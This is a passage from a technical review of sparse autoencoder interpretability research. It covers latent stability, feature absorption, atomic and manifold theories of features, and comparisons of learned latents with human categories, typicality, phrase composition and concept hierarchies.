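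Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE latents are stable units by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of some direction. If the small SAE has no latent for that direction, adding one that supplies 2 units reduces the error. If the small SAE already supplies those 2 units, adding the latent brings the total to 4 and increases the error, so the new latent has to replace an old one. They found both cases in SAEs for GPT-2. Small SAEs leave information out, and larger ones add some of it but also represent much of the old information differently.

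Some of the replacement latents were each similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. They look like combinations, such as the "blue square" latent discussed earlier, rather than subdivisions. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This resembles Katz and Fodor's decomposition of "bachelor", but the three parts fit Max Planck equally well. The result does show that a latent can be a single unit in one dictionary and a sum of units in another. Leask and colleagues leave open whether a single complete list of indivisible units exists, but they conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce one, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

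### The word "short"

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the broad latent still seems to be there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a clear case in an SAE that Google published for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 responds to "short" in its various forms.

Chanin and colleagues then traced the missing information about the first letter to latent 1085. They trained a probe to find the direction in the model's activations that marks words starting with S. Latent 1085 pointed only slightly along it, with about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity. But on "short" it was about five times as active as 6510 usually is, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as 6510 usually does. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the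 model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had much effect.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present. A hierarchy of features is therefore enough to cause absorption, even in data that fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it.

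*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, warns that the exceptions can be arbitrary. For example, a latent might respond to 95 per cent of words starting with S and miss the rest for no reason a person would recognise. A latent for BIRD could fail in the same way. Its failures might look like typicality effects but would probably follow a different pattern. Birds that people often write about are more likely to have their own latents, so the BIRD latent could be zero for robins and high for an obscure warbler.

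### Random dictionaries

Most evidence that latents are meaningful comes from how well people or language models can label them, and from how well the latents work as probes or as a means of changing the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this success depends on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of each SAE's parameters at or near their random starting values.

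Keeping the decoder directions close to their random starting values made little difference to performance. Descriptions of the latents predicted their activity with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary SAEs. The modified SAEs also did as well or better at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. However, the constraint was loose enough to leave plenty of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allowed a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value.

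In a stricter version, with the decoder completely fixed at random values, the variance explained fell from 85 to 58 per cent, and the scores for changing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But the best single latent for a concept, such as a person's profession, identified it as accurately as the best latent in a fully trained SAE (70 per cent in one comparison). With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Finding one latent that fits BIRD is therefore weak evidence unless a random dictionary does clearly worse.

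Stability is a better check than labels of whether latents reflect what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many latents still received accurate labels, but the large group of stable latents disappeared.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that models could have a definite set of units even though SAEs vary so much. Their theory starts from one postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. A model's vector for a text x is

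f(x) = A z(x)

The M columns of A are directions called atoms. The entries of z(x), called loadings, are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any text. The atoms must also be distinct enough that no two different sparse descriptions of this kind give the same vector. Formally, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

The first theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that also describe every text exactly. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but this one lets both vary. Suppose the original dictionary has M atoms and each text needs at most K of them. If the texts include sufficiently varied mixtures of every K atoms, any alternative needs at least K directions for some text, and an alternative with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K for some text. For example, if M is one million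 and K is 50, a dictionary with one direction fewer would need at least 100 for some text.

"Sufficiently varied" is a substantial assumption because it requires the atoms in a text to occur in many different proportions. If "blue" and "square" were always either fully on or fully off, a single "blue square" direction could replace the pair wherever they occur together. But one direction cannot reproduce both a text that is very blue and slightly square and one that is slightly blue and very square. The theorem therefore rules out combined latents only for atoms that vary in strength, and researchers don't know how many of a model's features do.

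A real SAE has far fewer latents than there are atoms, and it learns from a limited sample of text. Peng and colleagues illustrate what they expect in this case with an example about words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and who can have only a few words, might invent "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. With "tree" and "sidewalk" instead, they would still have two words but need only one to describe the lone tree. A small vocabulary should therefore consist mostly of the ordinary words most useful in that person's life, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

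The second theorem, the recovery principle, makes this exact. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m, with the right number of directions per text, recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

for some constant C. The data must meet certain conditions, the main one being that any atom sometimes occurs without any given other. The guarantee is weak. If the atom in nth place has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of m, so four times as many latents would guarantee only twice as many atoms.

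Simulations by Peng and colleagues did much better than that. Another version of the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, also fits the pattern. In this version, the true directions differed widely in frequency. The best SAE design recovered 43 per cent of them and three others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones.

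Hierarchies break the main condition because, for example, every dog is an animal. A third theorem covers families with one parent atom and two children. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active in nearly the same texts as the parent and each child, although their directions may differ from the true ones. The apparent conflict with the experiment by Chanin and colleagues comes from different assumptions about strength. In their artificial data, parent and child always had a strength of 1, so one latent could supply both. Peng and colleagues assume that the proportions vary and that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which rules out that solution.

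### How the atomic theory fared

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia, each of which turns a whole text into one vector.

The first prediction is that many latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger SAE, using Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents merely become narrower as SAEs grow. But the matches cover roughly 2,900 latents for each model, about 2 per cent of the largest SAE, and do not show how stable the rest are.

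The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched across pairs of SAEs trained on five collections of text. The median match for principal components was 1 per cent and the maximum was 15 per cent. PCA always gives the same components on the same data, so a test of repeatability alone would have favoured it, but the SAE latents depended less on the choice of data.

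The third prediction is that broad latents that vanish as an SAE grows will eventually return. Peng and colleagues used labelled examples of word beginnings, places and species, and picked the latent that best matched each label. On average, the matches were best at the two largest sizes. The table tracks the best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini model and shows the share of inputs with each beginning that activated it.

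| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip in the middle with the example of PET, DOG and CAT. An SAE with only one latent for this family learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two, it learns one latent for PET plus DOG and another for PET plus CAT, and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can represent each concept separately. The researchers call the blends molecules. One molecule in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which the largest SAE represented separately. The dip for "starts with a" disappeared when the researchers let more latents be active in the smaller SAEs, so too tight a limit on active latents may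 be a main cause of splitting.

These results are the best evidence so far that SAEs converge on something. However, the first two tests compare SAEs only with other SAEs, which share the same constraints and could share the same mistakes. The third uses independent labels, and the researchers checked their chosen matches on new examples, but a larger SAE still has more latents to choose a good match from. Embeddings of whole texts may also be organised differently from the activations for single tokens. Most reports of instability come from those activations, and Peng and colleagues name them as the natural next test.

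They also suggest that people and models may find similar concepts because both need sparse descriptions. The theorems do not prove this, since they compare dictionaries for a single set of vectors, and nobody has shown that a person's knowledge and a model's activations are built from the same z(x). An atom also need not be a concept anyone cares about, since "starts with ab" passed the test as well as many places and species did.

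### Circles, curves and tiles

Another response to the instability is that single directions are the wrong units. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. Their experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

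In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise from such cases. They describe an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds, which are smooth shapes of few dimensions:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Each mᵢ is a point on one manifold, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and fᵢ places that point in the activation space. The sum includes only the few manifolds relevant to the text. If every manifold is a straight line starting at zero, this is equivalent to the linear representation hypothesis.

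In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours formed curved arrangements. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around it. Moving an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model's output depends on these positions.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In the ideal case, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold. Their definition allows no more latents than that space has dimensions, so the limit for a circle is two. But a circle centred on zero needs three, because loadings can't be negative. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around such a circle. One run might learn three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might learn the same three turned by 60 degrees.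 The loadings would then be as follows.

| Day | Run 1: A | B | C | Run 2: D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tuesday | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wednesday | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Saturday | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Sunday | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

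Both runs reconstruct every day exactly, apart from rounding. But the closest directions in the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of the latents as shared. No latent represents a day, and a label such as "around the start of the week" for latent A would be misleading.

When more latents are available, they may tile the circle, each responding to one part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call the result shattering if the parts hardly overlap, with one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, and dilution if many partly redundant latents overlap. The six factors for neighbouring pairs of colours in the earlier colour ring example are also a tiling.

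Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes. With about four, they came close to capture, and with more they moved into dilution. They then tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. None captured the manifolds compactly, and a good reconstruction took many more latents than the manifolds had dimensions. For calendar years, many latents responded to a particular final digit, such as the 7 in 1987 and 1997, while others carried information about the decade.

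### Putting the pieces back together

If the latents for one manifold are scattered through a dictionary, someone has to find out which belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

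p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j affect each other after accounting for all the other latents. For two latents on their own, each active half the time, a J of −1 means that they are both active or both inactive only 12 per cent of the time. Latents for Monday and Tuesday would have a negative J because they rarely occur on the same token, whereas latents that jointly span a circle would have a positive J. A strongly positive or negative J suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

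The method, applied to an SAE with no labels, put latents for temperature, colour and political bias into separate groups. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, about uncertainty and measurement error in science. These examples are promising, but Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, because dilution blurs the pattern of activity it depends on.

### Where the two replies conflict

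Both replies accept that SAEs vary and deny that this makes them useless. They differ about what stays the same.

| | Atomic theory | Geometric account |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One direction | A whole curve or surface, and the space it spans |
| A new random start | Common atoms reappear, rare ones may not | Individual latents may change, but the space they span reappears |
| A larger SAE | Broad latents return beside narrow ones | More latents divide the same shape more finely |
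| What researchers should do | Train larger SAEs with enough active latents | Study latents in groups |

Gerasimov and colleagues' results give some support to both accounts. The large stable group is what the atomic theory predicts. The unstable latents from one run lay in nearly the same space as those from other runs, as the geometric account predicts. But that space covered about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and many of the latents in it responded to fragments of words. It could contain many small manifolds, but nobody has shown that it does.

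The atomic theory also has trouble explaining how stability changes with the limit on active latents. If a tight limit causes the blending, relaxing it should make latents more stable, at least until it reaches the true K. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, raising the limit from 32 to 80 latents per token reduced the share of stable latents from 62 to 50 per cent. This could still fit the theory if the true K for GPT-2 is below 32, but K would have to be established independently of the results the theory is supposed to explain.

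Curved shapes are consistent with both replies. Peng and colleagues show that small sets of latents can reproduce the manifolds for dates and colours, and argue that ordinary atoms will form such shapes if they tend to be active together. On that view, the circle of days consists of atoms, whereas on the other view the latents divide the circle arbitrarily. Days of the week are a poor test because there are only seven, and an SAE could end up with one latent for each on either view.

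Hue would be a better test case, since it varies continuously. Researchers could train SAEs of increasing size from many random starts on the same activations, and record where on the colour circle each latent is most active. If the atomic theory is right, these positions should stabilise as the SAEs grow and agree between runs, perhaps at red, yellow, green and blue. If the latents divide the circle arbitrarily, their number should keep rising and their positions should keep shifting from run to run, while the plane containing the circle stays the same. An SAE could then still capture everything the model represents about colour, but RED would be a region of the circle, much as Gärdenfors proposed, rather than a single latent.

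## Learned factors tested against human categories, phrases and hierarchies

A latent could reappear in every SAE, whatever the SAE's size or random seed, and still not match any human concept. Researchers can check for a match only by comparing the latent with data about people. Psychologists collected suitable data on category membership and typicality decades ago, and recent studies have used these data to test both language models' activations and the latents that SAEs extract from those activations.

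### Category borders and typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories from two of Rosch's studies and McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of unstable category borders. The items come with people's ratings, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The researchers tested the same words in more than 40 models. Most were text-generating language models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The others included BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words, and Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The researchers took each word's vector at the input layer, before the model processes any context, and at every later layer, with the word in a sentence such as "This is a chair."

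To test category borders, they used k-means to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, and calculated the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusters and the categories. Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's cluster helps in guessing its category, and the adjustment subtracts the amount expected by chance. With four birds and four tools, AMI is 1 if one cluster contains all the birds and the other all the tools. If each cluster contains two of each, knowing the cluster doesn't help, and AMI is about 0 or slightly below.

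All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. During training, OLMo-7B's score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting rankings with people's. The table gives the correlations for the largest set of ratings, covering 552 items.

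| Model | At the input layer | At the layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (has only one layer) |
| CLIP, text part | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at ordering the items within them. A network could well need to discard some differences between robins and penguins to treat both as birds, but the choice of measure may also matter. The vector for "bird" reflects all the ways people use the word in writing, including "bird flu" and "early bird". Zheng and colleagues instead compared each object with the average of its category's members and found a median correlation of 0.55, though they also used different objects and categories.

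The description of the typicality test is also inconsistent. The main text describes a comparison with the category name, but the table captions describe one with the centre of a cluster. If higher human scores mean less typical items, as the captions state, a positive correlation would indicate disagreement.

### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between people and models with an idea from information theory called the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. It describes how to compress data as far as possible while keeping the information that matters for some purpose. Categories compress in this sense. "Bird" is a convenient summary of thousands of species, but it leaves out how they differ. The researchers had no particular purpose to measure against, so they used distances between vectors instead:

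L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β sets how much distortion counts towards L. If eight items all belong to one category, I(X; C) is 0 bits and distortion is at its highest. If each item has its own category, I(X; C) is 3 bits and distortion is zero. Two categories of four give 1 bit and a distortion in between. A lower L means a better balance between the two quantities.

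With β set to 1, clusters of the models' vectors had lower L than human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning and support flexible reasoning.

An invented example shows a problem with this conclusion. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the canary at 1, the penguin at 4 and the trout at 5. People put the three birds together, but k-means groups the penguin with the trout.

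| Grouping | I(X; C) | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: robin, canary and penguin; trout | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| k-means: robin and canary; penguin and trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

People's grouping does worse because the model puts the penguin near the trout, and k-means chooses clusters to keep the model's distances within each cluster small. Human categories will therefore tend to look inefficient whenever they differ from the model's clusters. To test whether they are inefficient, we would have to measure distortion by how similar people find the items. Zaslavsky and colleagues used human colour perception this way and found that colour vocabularies are close to optimal.

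The claim about flexible reasoning also lacks a direct test. Shani and colleagues did find no clear relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 13 models (correlation −0.20). This suggests that compact clusters don't make a model more capable, but it doesn't show what people gain from less compact ones.

### Comparing sets of active latents

An SAE might reveal human categories that are hard to see in the raw activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by repeating the comparisons of borders and typicality with SAE latents. It measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for either. If "robin" activates 50 latents, "canary" activates 60 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/80, or 0.375.

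The researchers first checked whether this measure picks up any meaning. They took 30,000 snippets of text and grouped those that activated similar sets of latents. Many groups made sense, such as one about political conferences and summits.

They then tested eight language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Gemma 3 27B (27 billion). They used six SAEs for each Gemma model, two each for GPT-2 and Llama, and one for Mistral. The table shows AMI at the best layer.

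| Model | Activations | Best SAE | Worst SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The best SAE did slightly better than the activations for the three largest Gemma models, but choosing the best of six after seeing the results gives the SAEs an advantage. For GPT-2 and Llama, the latents did clearly worse. The results show no sign that SAEs make the boundaries between human categories clearer than the activations do.

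Bolik and colleagues found scores of only 0.06 to 0.12 for the models' own vectors at the input layer. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45 for this layer, but most values in their detailed table are below 0.15. The evidence that models separate human categories therefore comes mainly from later layers.

For most categories, the correlations between latent overlap and people's typicality ratings varied around zero. Part of the reason may be that the overlap measure treats every latent as either on or off. If a latent for birds had a value of 6 for "robin" and 2 for "penguin", the difference could represent typicality, but the measure would count both words equally as having the latent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the raw activations keep such differences and also matched people's ratings poorly. A more direct test would be to find the latent that best picks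 out birds and check whether its values rise with typicality.

### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues also tested how latents combine in phrases. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate roughly the union of the latents for "yellow" and "shovel".

Suppose "shovel" activates ten latents, including ones for tools, digging and gardens, and "yellow" activates three others. "Yellow shovel" should then activate all 13. If four of the ten shovel latents switch off, the lost-latent rate is 40 per cent. The researchers measured this rate at the word "shovel", comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is a yellow shovel". These models process text from left to right, so the activation for "shovel" can reflect the adjective before it.

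SAEs can pass such a test under favourable conditions. In artificial data made from known, nearly perpendicular directions, sufficiently wide SAEs usually came close to the expected union of latents when two directions were present at once. They did much worse on 200 sequences of real phrases in which a noun gained up to five adjectives, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents switched off. In deeper layers, a single adjective switched off about half. Further adjectives switched off more, but the first usually had the largest effect.

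Some of the losses may be due to the words before "shovel" rather than the concept of a shovel, since the noun follows "a" in the first sentence and an adjective in the second. Grindrod's example of "growing" showed that latents can respond to a word's grammatical role, and such latents ought to change here. Comparing with a phrase such as "This is another shovel" would show how many latents switch off when the words before the noun change but the description doesn't.

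In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Around 80 per cent of these were close to zero on the noun when they switched off, so the new activation matched them only weakly instead of strongly opposing them. In Mistral, by contrast, nearly all the lost latents were clearly negative.

Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses. The first was interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. Suppose a latent for digging has a value of 1, and each unit of "yellow" reduces it by 0.3. Adding 4 units of "yellow" gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the latent switches off even though the phrase is still about digging tools. To test this explanation, they added random mixtures of SAE directions to the activations for nouns. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights sometimes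 switched off as many latents as real adjectives did, but mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives tended to increase with depth. In the other models, the mixtures caused heavy losses whether the weights were positive or negative.

The researchers conclude that interference probably contributes but isn't enough to explain the pattern. Their mixtures contained up to 2,000 directions and were as long as the original activation, so the effect of adding one may be very different from the effect of a single adjective.

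The other explanation was absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for painted tools, might take over from a general latent for tools. The Gemma SAEs have a Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that the general latents have to work without the specific ones. But the losses followed broadly similar patterns in all the SAE designs. This counts against absorption as the main cause, though the Matryoshka design does not eliminate absorption.

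The GPT-2 SAEs could not pass the test because they were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Every latent that switches on for "yellow" therefore forces another to switch off. The Gemma SAEs have no such limit but also lost many latents, so the limit can't explain the overall result. The main figures come from the smallest Gemma model, but the larger ones gave similar results.

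### Would people pass the same test?

Bolik and colleagues describe their result as a mismatch between latents and human judgement, but they assumed what people would judge and did not test it. Psychological research gives reason to doubt that human concepts combine by simple union. A typical pet has fur and a typical fish lives in the sea, but PET FISH keeps neither property. In the model by Smith, Osherson and colleagues, BLUE APPLE loses the usual colours of an apple. An adjective can also make people less sure of properties it seems irrelevant to. For example, people were less sure that baby ducks have webbed feet than that ducks do.

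YELLOW SHOVEL might therefore lose "grey" and perhaps "made of metal", since many yellow shovels are plastic toys. A word for an object's condition could have a larger effect, because a broken shovel may no longer be useful for digging. An SAE that passed the union test perfectly would keep these properties, and so would combine concepts less like people do.

It still seems unlikely that people would give up half of what they know about shovels on hearing that one is yellow. Researchers could measure this by asking one group to list properties of shovels and another to list properties of yellow shovels. But under Rosch and colleagues' cut-off of six people out of 20, "has a handle" would count as lost if seven people listed it for shovels and five for yellow shovels, although the two groups hardly differed. A small change can also push an SAE latent across its threshold. Comparing the strength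 of each property or latent in the two conditions would be fairer than counting how many disappear.

### What a hierarchy of latents should do

People know that every chicken is a bird, so latents that match human concepts should have a similar relation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for such a relation. The table applies them to a parent latent for birds and a child latent for chickens.

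| Requirement | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for something people can recognise |
| Abstractness | The bird latent is more general than the chicken latent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of the bird latent have something in common |
| Implication | When the chicken latent is active, the bird latent is active too |
| Dominance | When both are active, the bird latent is usually at least as strong |
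| Refinement | When the bird latent is active, a latent for some kind of bird often is too |
| Correlation | The stronger the most active child is, the stronger the bird latent is |

Grandien and colleagues turned each requirement into a score that needs no human labels. For instance, they measured how general a latent is by the variety of images that activate it. They tested this score on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The score correctly rated the parent category as more general in 94 per cent of parent–child pairs.

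They then compared six SAE designs, each with about 6,100 latents, on three models that process images. One design has a hierarchy built in. For the others, they made one latent the parent of another if the parent was active on at least 90 per cent of the images that activated the child, giving more weight to images that activated the child strongly. This rule ensures that the hierarchies score well on implication, so the other scores are more informative. The table shows the results for CLIP. The third level contains the grandchildren of the most general latents.

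| SAE design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or below | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but parents and children vary inconsistently |
| EWG-SAE (separate sparsity limits for groups of latents) | 974 | 3 | No real improvement on TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | More consistent activity, but mostly general latents |
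| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 | The deepest hierarchy, with children often active alongside parents |
| H-SAE (built-in hierarchy) | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent activity by design, but children often have no clear meaning |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No hierarchy |

The matching pursuit design chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. Once it has used a latent for birds, a similar one for chickens would explain little of what remains, so it is unlikely to be chosen. The design gave the best reconstruction of CLIP's activations, leaving 6 per cent of the variance unexplained compared with 11 per cent for TopK, but it produced no hierarchy.

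Even the deepest hierarchy was partly an effect of repetition, because some of its latents nearly duplicated one another instead of representing narrower concepts, as in a chain from animals to birds to chickens. About 1,700 latents overlapped heavily with a sibling, and the researchers consider them potentially redundant.

### Absorption by degrees

In ordinary absorption, the latent for chickens switches off the latent for birds. Grandien and colleagues found a softer version, in which both latents are active but the bird latent gets weaker as the chicken latent gets stronger. This happened in a substantial number of parent–child groups for every design that produced a hierarchy, including the Matryoshka designs that reduce ordinary absorption.

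Suppose the direction for chickens contains some of the direction for birds, so that each unit of "chicken" also supplies half a unit of "bird". If three photographs each contain 5 units of "bird", the bird latent only has to supply what is missing:

| Photograph | Chicken latent | Supplied by the chicken latent | Bird latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant chicken | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chicken in a farmyard | 4 | 2 | 3 |
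| Close-up of a chicken | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect, and the bird latent is always active when the chicken latent is, so this pair passes the implication test. But reading the bird latent as a measure of typicality would make the clearest chicken the least typical bird. Training does not penalise this if the total is right. Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to reconsider how sparse SAEs should be, since a less sparse one with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful.

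Their hierarchies also differ from human ones in what counts as a parent. One group placed roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Another included angels among the birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. A latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools and billiards, which suggests that CLIP's training on captions linked two meanings of the word. The researchers deliberately let a child be an aspect of its parent, as a racket is of tennis. This is a reasonable way to organise a large dictionary, but people draw different conclusions about kinds and aspects. They expect a hen, but not an egg, to have most of the properties of chickens, such as feathers.

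### Hierarchies as right angles

A model's own vectors might contain the hierarchy even if SAEs distort it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how these vectors should be arranged if the linear representation hypothesis holds. It extends earlier work, which dealt mainly with contrasts such as male and female, to concepts such as ANIMAL that have no natural opposite.

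In their theory, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept. For example, let ANIMAL be (1, 0, 0), BIRD (1, 1, 0) and FISH (1, 0, 1). The step from ANIMAL to BIRD is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to ANIMAL. BIRD and FISH both contain one unit of ANIMAL, so changing a bird into a fish leaves its animal part untouched. The union test checked for the same property in adjectives, and absorption breaks it in SAEs. The theory also predicts that the members of a simple set of categories, such as bird, fish, mammal and reptile, form the corners of a simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron.

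Park and colleagues found the predicted right angles and shapes in Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these patterns appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the vectors for "robin", "canary", "trout" and "salmon" all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the vector for a category is the average of its members. ANIMAL is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and BIRD is (½, ½, 0, 0). BIRD minus ANIMAL is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with ANIMAL is 0, as the theory requires. But the same calculation also gives 0 for a meaningless category of robins and trout, (½, 0, ½, 0). Almost any four points in a space with many dimensions also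 form a tetrahedron, whether or not they belong together. To establish that a model represents a hierarchy, researchers therefore need to show that real categories fit the pattern better than arbitrary ones.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the pattern differently, deriving the geometry from how often words appear near one another in text. For parts of WordNet with a regular branching structure, the theory predicts that the first principal components of word2vec's vectors separate broad groups and later ones separate finer groups. The researchers found the same pattern in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real, but the right angles are only approximate and follow from the statistics of the text. The result closely resembles what Saxe and colleagues found for tables of properties, and it means even PCA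 can recover much of a hierarchy.

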